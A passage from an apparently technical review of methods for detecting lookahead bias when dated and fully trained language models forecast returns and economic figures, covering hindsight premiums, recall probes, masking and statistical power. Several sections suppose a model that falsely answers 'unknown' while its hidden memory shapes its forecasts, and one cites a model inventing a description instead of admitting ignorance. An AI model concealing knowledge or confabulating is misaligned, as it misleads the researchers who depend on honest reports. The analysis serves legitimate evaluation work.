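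*DatedGPT* measures how well each model predicts text from different years, and finds a clear reversal at the model's cutoff. It also gives an example of real ignorance. When asked about Claude Code, a product released in 2025, the 2024 model invented a wrong description instead of saying that it didn't know. GPT-4o, by contrast, refused most questions about growth after an artificial limit set in the user's message.

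### What hindsight adds to a forecast

Two versions from the same model family come close to the ideal comparison. *DatedGPT* makes this comparison on 61,290 sets of headlines from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company on one day. A model rates the news as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, and the researchers check whether the rating predicts the next day's return. In the clean condition, each version rates only headlines from the year after its cutoff. In the other condition, the 2024 version rates all the headlines.

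With the chat version of DatedGPT, a one-standard-deviation rise in the clean rating was associated with a return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. With the 2024 version, the figure was 33.0. For Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model without chat training, the figure rose from 29.6 to 32.7. ChronoGPT showed no such gain, but it predicted returns poorly in both conditions.

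*DatedGPT* also reports a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, from this regression:

return = β₁F + β₂(B − F) + company and date effects + error

F is the clean rating and B is the rating from the 2024 version. The premium is based on β₂, which measures what B adds to F. But B could add something even without hindsight, because two models make different errors on the same headline and a second rating therefore improves on the first. Replacing B with the rating from a second clean model, trained with different random choices, would help separate the two effects by showing how much of the premium remains. The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is the better estimate of what hindsight adds, because it compares two single ratings.

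Even that estimate depends on the two versions being equally good at everything except hindsight. *DatedGPT* argues that they are, because each version was trained from scratch on the same amount of text. The argument is weaker for Kelly and colleagues' models, because versions with later cutoffs have also had more training, although *DatedGPT* says those models' clean performance was stable after 2014.

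### A clean comparison or a relevant one

The clean versions show what a small model would have forecast, but researchers usually want to know what a large one would have forecast. Songrun He and colleagues compare their ChronoGPT-Instruct models with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, which is similar in size but was trained on about 31 times as much text. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct's replies only 13 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the version.

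They therefore treat the result without leakage as a lower bound. Trading on ChronoGPT-Instruct's ratings of news gave a Sharpe ratio, which is average return relative to its variability, of 0.95. A comparison model whose training data also included later text reached 1.76. They divide the first ratio by the second and conclude that at least 54 percent of the apparent ability to predict returns remains without leakage. The rest could come from leakage, from the comparison model being more capable, or from both.

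Partial identification puts the share that survives between 54 and 100 percent, if greater skill would not have lowered the clean score and hindsight did not lower the other score. Similarly, if a 4-billion-parameter model trained up to 2015 gets 55 of the 100 questions right, and a larger one would have done at least as well, the larger model's score must lie between 55 and 100 rather than between 0 and 100. The assumption that the larger model would do at least as well is plausible on average but could fail on questions chosen because they surprised well-informed people.

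Kelly and colleagues find that greater scale narrows the gap between dated and ordinary models. Their investment portfolios, built from the models' internal representations of text, performed close to portfolios that used text from the whole period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) cites a larger dated model, talkie, a "vintage" model from 1930 with 13 billion parameters. Talkie would be more useful for checking a game character from that period than for forecasting a referendum in 2016.

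### Questions from after the cutoff

Testers can avoid retraining by asking the fully trained model about events after its training cutoff. For those questions, it serves as a full-size never-informed model. Using its score to estimate how a never-informed model would do on earlier events requires assuming that the later questions are equally difficult. Li and colleagues relied less on this assumption by giving the same questions to two models with different cutoffs.

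The cutoff is also blurred. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past economic figures. For most of the series, its errors roughly doubled over the year before its April 2024 cutoff. They suggest that training data contain less about the last few months because books and academic papers on a period appear much later. Answers to questions from just before a cutoff are therefore a mix of recall and guesses, so testers should leave a gap between the two sets of questions.

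Small samples are a more common problem. Many researchers report accuracy on a large set of earlier questions, then add a few later ones as a check. If the two scores are similar, they conclude that memory did not matter. Proposition 2 of Lopez-Lira and colleagues explains why this is unsafe. When the later set is much smaller, nearly all the uncertainty about the gap comes from it:

standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

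The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy on later questions and n is the number of those questions. With 60 percent accuracy on 17 questions, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/17), or about 0.12, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 83 percent.

Suppose memory raises accuracy on the earlier questions from 60 to 70 percent. The chance that a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects the gap is:

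Φ(0.10/0.119 − 1.645) ≈ 0.21

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The test would miss the gap about four times in five. The researcher would need about 150 later questions, or more than twelve years of monthly figures, to detect it 80 percent of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that researchers with enough later questions should use the results on them as the main result, and that those without enough can't use them to rule out memory as an explanation.

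Seventeen questions can still be enough to detect a large gap. GPT-4o put inflation, unemployment and the ten-year interest rate on the correct side of a threshold for 98 or 99 percent of the months before its cutoff. For the 17 months after the cutoff, the figures were 47, 53 and 29 percent respectively. The formula overstates how much information those months provide, because it treats them as independent when unemployment in one month is usually close to unemployment in the next.

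More data of the same kind would solve this problem, unlike the one in the two-world proof. However, even a precise score on later questions measures only the model's skill on those questions. Restriction, suppression and role-play all remain possible explanations if the model gets the same score on earlier events when given a date instruction.

### Measuring what the model recalls

The June 2026 version of *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a test that works on events before the cutoff. It starts from a simple model of how memory enters a forecast:

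forecast = what the text justifies + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. L is the strength of the model's memory of the outcome, from 0 to 1, and γ is how much that memory affects its forecasts. In gating, the memory exists but γ is zero, so it has no effect.

To measure L, the researchers ask Llama-3.3-70B whether a company's share price went up or down on a certain day. They give the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date, but no news, and tell the model to answer "unknown" if it doesn't recall. They then add the probabilities of "up" and "down":

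L = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose roughly 318 percent in the next day's trading. Given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. A backtest in which the model reads the Kodak headline and judges whether the news is good may therefore be measuring recall.

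The test combines L with the model's ordinary forecasts, which it makes from headlines without being told what happened next:

return = φF + ηL + δ(F × L) + company and date effects + error

F is 1 if the model rates the headline as good, 0 if neutral and −1 if bad. A positive δ means the forecasts work better where the model remembers the outcome. The sample contains 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023.

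On its own, a one-step rise in F was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the researchers added L, the effect of F was 0.141 points where L was 0 and 0.303 where L was 1. A rise of one standard deviation in L added 0.067 points to the effect of F, about a third of the original 0.21. The recall query alone also predicted returns, but only on days when L was above its median, so the model had memorized real information.

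L was at least 0.95 for about 23 percent of the cases before the model's cutoff in December 2023, but below 0.0001 for every query about 2024. This is good evidence that L depends on the model's training data.

δ was no longer statistically significant in 2024 either, which the researchers take as support for their explanation. That result is much weaker evidence, because L hardly varied in 2024. The estimate of δ was about 10,172, with a standard error of roughly 9,600, so the data could not have detected an effect of 0.162 like the earlier one, or even one thousands of times larger.

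A second application, in which the researchers had the model predict companies' investment spending from transcripts of calls with investors, raises a further doubt. Again δ was positive before the cutoff and not significant after it. But the difference between P(up) and P(down) still predicted spending after the cutoff, when the model couldn't have remembered it. The probabilities were around one in ten million. They may have reflected a general impression of which companies invest heavily, especially since this later test compared companies within an industry instead of tracking each company over time.

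### When important news is also memorable

The test identifies the influence of memory only if L is unrelated to anything else that makes headlines more predictive. The Kodak example makes this doubtful, because the large price move is both why the model remembers the day and why the headline was informative.

In the proof, a forecast can be as large as the expected price move, but the actual ratings take only three values. A headline that justifies a 10 percent rise is rated 1, and so is one that justifies a 0.1 percent rise. If big news is both easier to remember and followed by bigger moves, δ will be positive even when γ is zero. The researchers suggest that testing after the cutoff would expose this problem, because important companies would still be important. But L barely varies after the cutoff, so the test can't expose it here.

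The test can also miss a real leak. Let V be the variance of the surprises divided by the variance of what the text justifies. Under the researchers' model, the slope of the outcome on the forecast is:

slope = (1 + γLV) / (1 + γ²L²V)

With γ = 0.5 and V = 1, the slope rises from 1 where the model remembers nothing to 1.2 where L is 1. If V is 100, a more realistic value for daily share prices, the slope is 4.8 where L is 0.1 and about 2 where L is 1. A regression that tests for a steady rise could easily miss this pattern. The proof therefore assumes that the slope never falls as L increases, and the researchers recommend checking this assumption by estimating the slope separately for different ranges of L.

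### An insincere "unknown"

In the recall query, an answer of "unknown" counts as not knowing, but a model can deny knowledge that affects its other answers. How much this weakens the test depends on when the model does it.

Suppose the model remembers the outcome for 50 of 100 days, and that a forecast has an effect of 0.303 percentage points on those days and 0.141 on the others. If the model always reports remembering, the measured difference is the true one, 0.162. If it answers "unknown" on a random 25 of the remembered days, the "unknown" group contains 75 days with an average effect of 0.195. The measured difference falls to 0.108, which is still detectable with a large enough sample.

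If the model answers "unknown" every time, L doesn't vary and the test detects nothing. The test could even give the wrong sign. If the model reports only memories that it doesn't use in its forecasts, the effect is 0.141 on the days it reports remembering and 0.195 on the rest.

Reading probabilities instead of words can reveal some concealed memory, because a model may output "unknown" while still assigning slightly more probability to the correct direction. A tester could also remove the "unknown" option and see whether the model's forced answers beat chance. A model that had learned to conceal its memory thoroughly could show no sign of it on either check. A positive δ is evidence against restriction, subject to the doubt about important news, while a δ near zero is consistent with gating, concealed memory or no memory. Even a clearly positive δ doesn't show what the never-informed model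 would have forecast.

### Errors that lean towards the future

Crane and colleagues look for hindsight in a model's mistakes instead of its successes. A very accurate forecast might come from skill, but even a skilled forecaster could not make an error that depends on the following quarter's news without having seen that news.

They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for US economic growth in each quarter and told it to use no later information. Its recall error, e, is the true first figure minus the model's answer. The next quarter's surprise, w, is that quarter's growth minus what professional forecasters had expected:

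eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

wₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − (professional forecast of yₜ₊₁ made in quarter t)

If the model blurs neighbouring quarters together, an unexpectedly strong spring will raise its answer for the previous winter. This will lower its recall error for that winter, so e and w will move in opposite directions. If the model uses only earlier information, e and w should be unrelated.

Crane and colleagues found no relationship in a simple comparison. They then controlled for growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for forecasters' expectations. With these controls, a surprise one percentage point higher was associated with an answer for the previous quarter that was 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989, and 0.16 points higher from 1990 onwards, excluding 2020. There was no clear relationship over the whole period including 2020, though the extreme swings of the pandemic year may have hidden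 it.

Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and point out that heavy blurring should have been visible even without controls. The test also assumes that professional forecasters use nearly all the information available to them. If they overlook something predictable, the "surprise" is partly foreseeable, and a model could honestly allow for it. Crane and colleagues reply that a model with such insight should also have been able to avoid these errors.

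A separate test found that the model also mixes different versions of the same figure. When asked for the first published growth rate, with no limit on what information it could use, the model gave answers that were roughly a blend of two thirds the first figure and one third the revised one. If a growth rate of 2.0 percent was later revised to 2.4, the blend would be about 2.1. The model was also unreliable about when figures came out. On a typical day, there was a good chance that it treated at least one major figure as published when it wasn't. A model could therefore try to follow a date instruction and still use later data because it has the wrong release date.

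This method needs a model with an imperfect memory, because a model that recalls every figure exactly makes no errors to examine. GPT-4o came close to that for recent years. Finding no relationship between a model's errors and the next quarter's surprise would not establish restriction. The errors might also be unrelated if the model replaced each remembered figure with what a forecaster of the time would have said, or added random noise to the correct answer.

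### Hiding names and dates

Masking removes the clues that might trigger a memory. The tester replaces Apple's name, the figures and the dates with labels such as "name_x", instead of telling the model to ignore what happened to the company. The model isn't told to hold anything back, which removes one reason for suppression or role-play.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for valid masking:

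- **Future-invariance.** The fully trained and never-informed models would give the same answer to the masked question.
- **Detectable skill.** The model does better than a suitable baseline on the masked questions.

If the model does no better than the baseline, it may lack the skill, or the masking may have removed information that anyone would need. These two explanations are as hard to tell apart as real and feigned ignorance.

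The first condition is hard to meet with long texts. GPT-4o tried to name companies from the masked opening statements of their calls with investors. It succeeded on every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and on more than 85 percent of those by each of four other large technology companies. Among other firms, it named 66 percent of the large ones, 41 percent of the medium-sized and 31 percent of the small. It once identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter of 2018, from a text with no names or numbers. The remaining clues included design centers, a large order and a change in the tax laws.

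Lopez-Lira and colleagues say that if a model can name the company, this proves that the masked task is not future-invariant. Naming the company is strong grounds for suspicion, but under their own definition what matters is whether the model's answer would change, and a model might recognize Apple without using what happened next. For the large technology companies other than Apple, GPT-4o identified the exact quarter for less than 7 percent of calls. When it could not identify the quarter, it could use only general hindsight, such as knowing that Nvidia later did very well, though that could still affect a forecast.

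Recognizing a company also doesn't require remembering the news in question. When GPT-4o read a month of masked headlines about one company, it named the company 21 percent of the time before its training cutoff and 29 percent of the time after it, although the later sample had only 133 cases. It could probably identify the company from the kind of business.

Single headlines reveal much less. For the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 1.4 percent of the time, and always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0 percent of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that GPT-4o recognized the companies.

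Lopez-Lira and colleagues then disguised the headlines more thoroughly. They had GPT-4o rewrite each headline as a sentence about its likely economic effect, masked that sentence, and asked whether the share price would rise or fall. Accuracy for the seven technology companies ranged from 50.7 to 58.2 percent, which they count as detectable skill. But Microsoft's 50.7 percent, over about 1,300 days, is well within the range expected from chance. GPT-4o still identified Apple from 46 percent of the disguised texts but Nvidia from fewer than 1 percent.

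The more detail a tester removes, the less the model has to forecast from. "A company reported weak demand" reveals almost nothing, while a mention of weak demand for smartphones in China in late 2018 points to Apple. Masking can also improve forecasts for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study by Glasserman and Lin in which anonymized headlines gave better forecasts than the originals, apparently because general knowledge of the companies had distracted the model. A change in accuracy after masking therefore doesn't measure how much the model had remembered.

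Even if the model can't name the company, the tester needs a reason to believe that it isn't using other clues, such as the industry or the state of the economy, to draw on later knowledge. GPT-4o identified the correct industry, out of five, for 62 percent of disguised texts about consumer businesses. A model that says it doesn't recognize a company may have failed to recognize it or may be concealing that it did.
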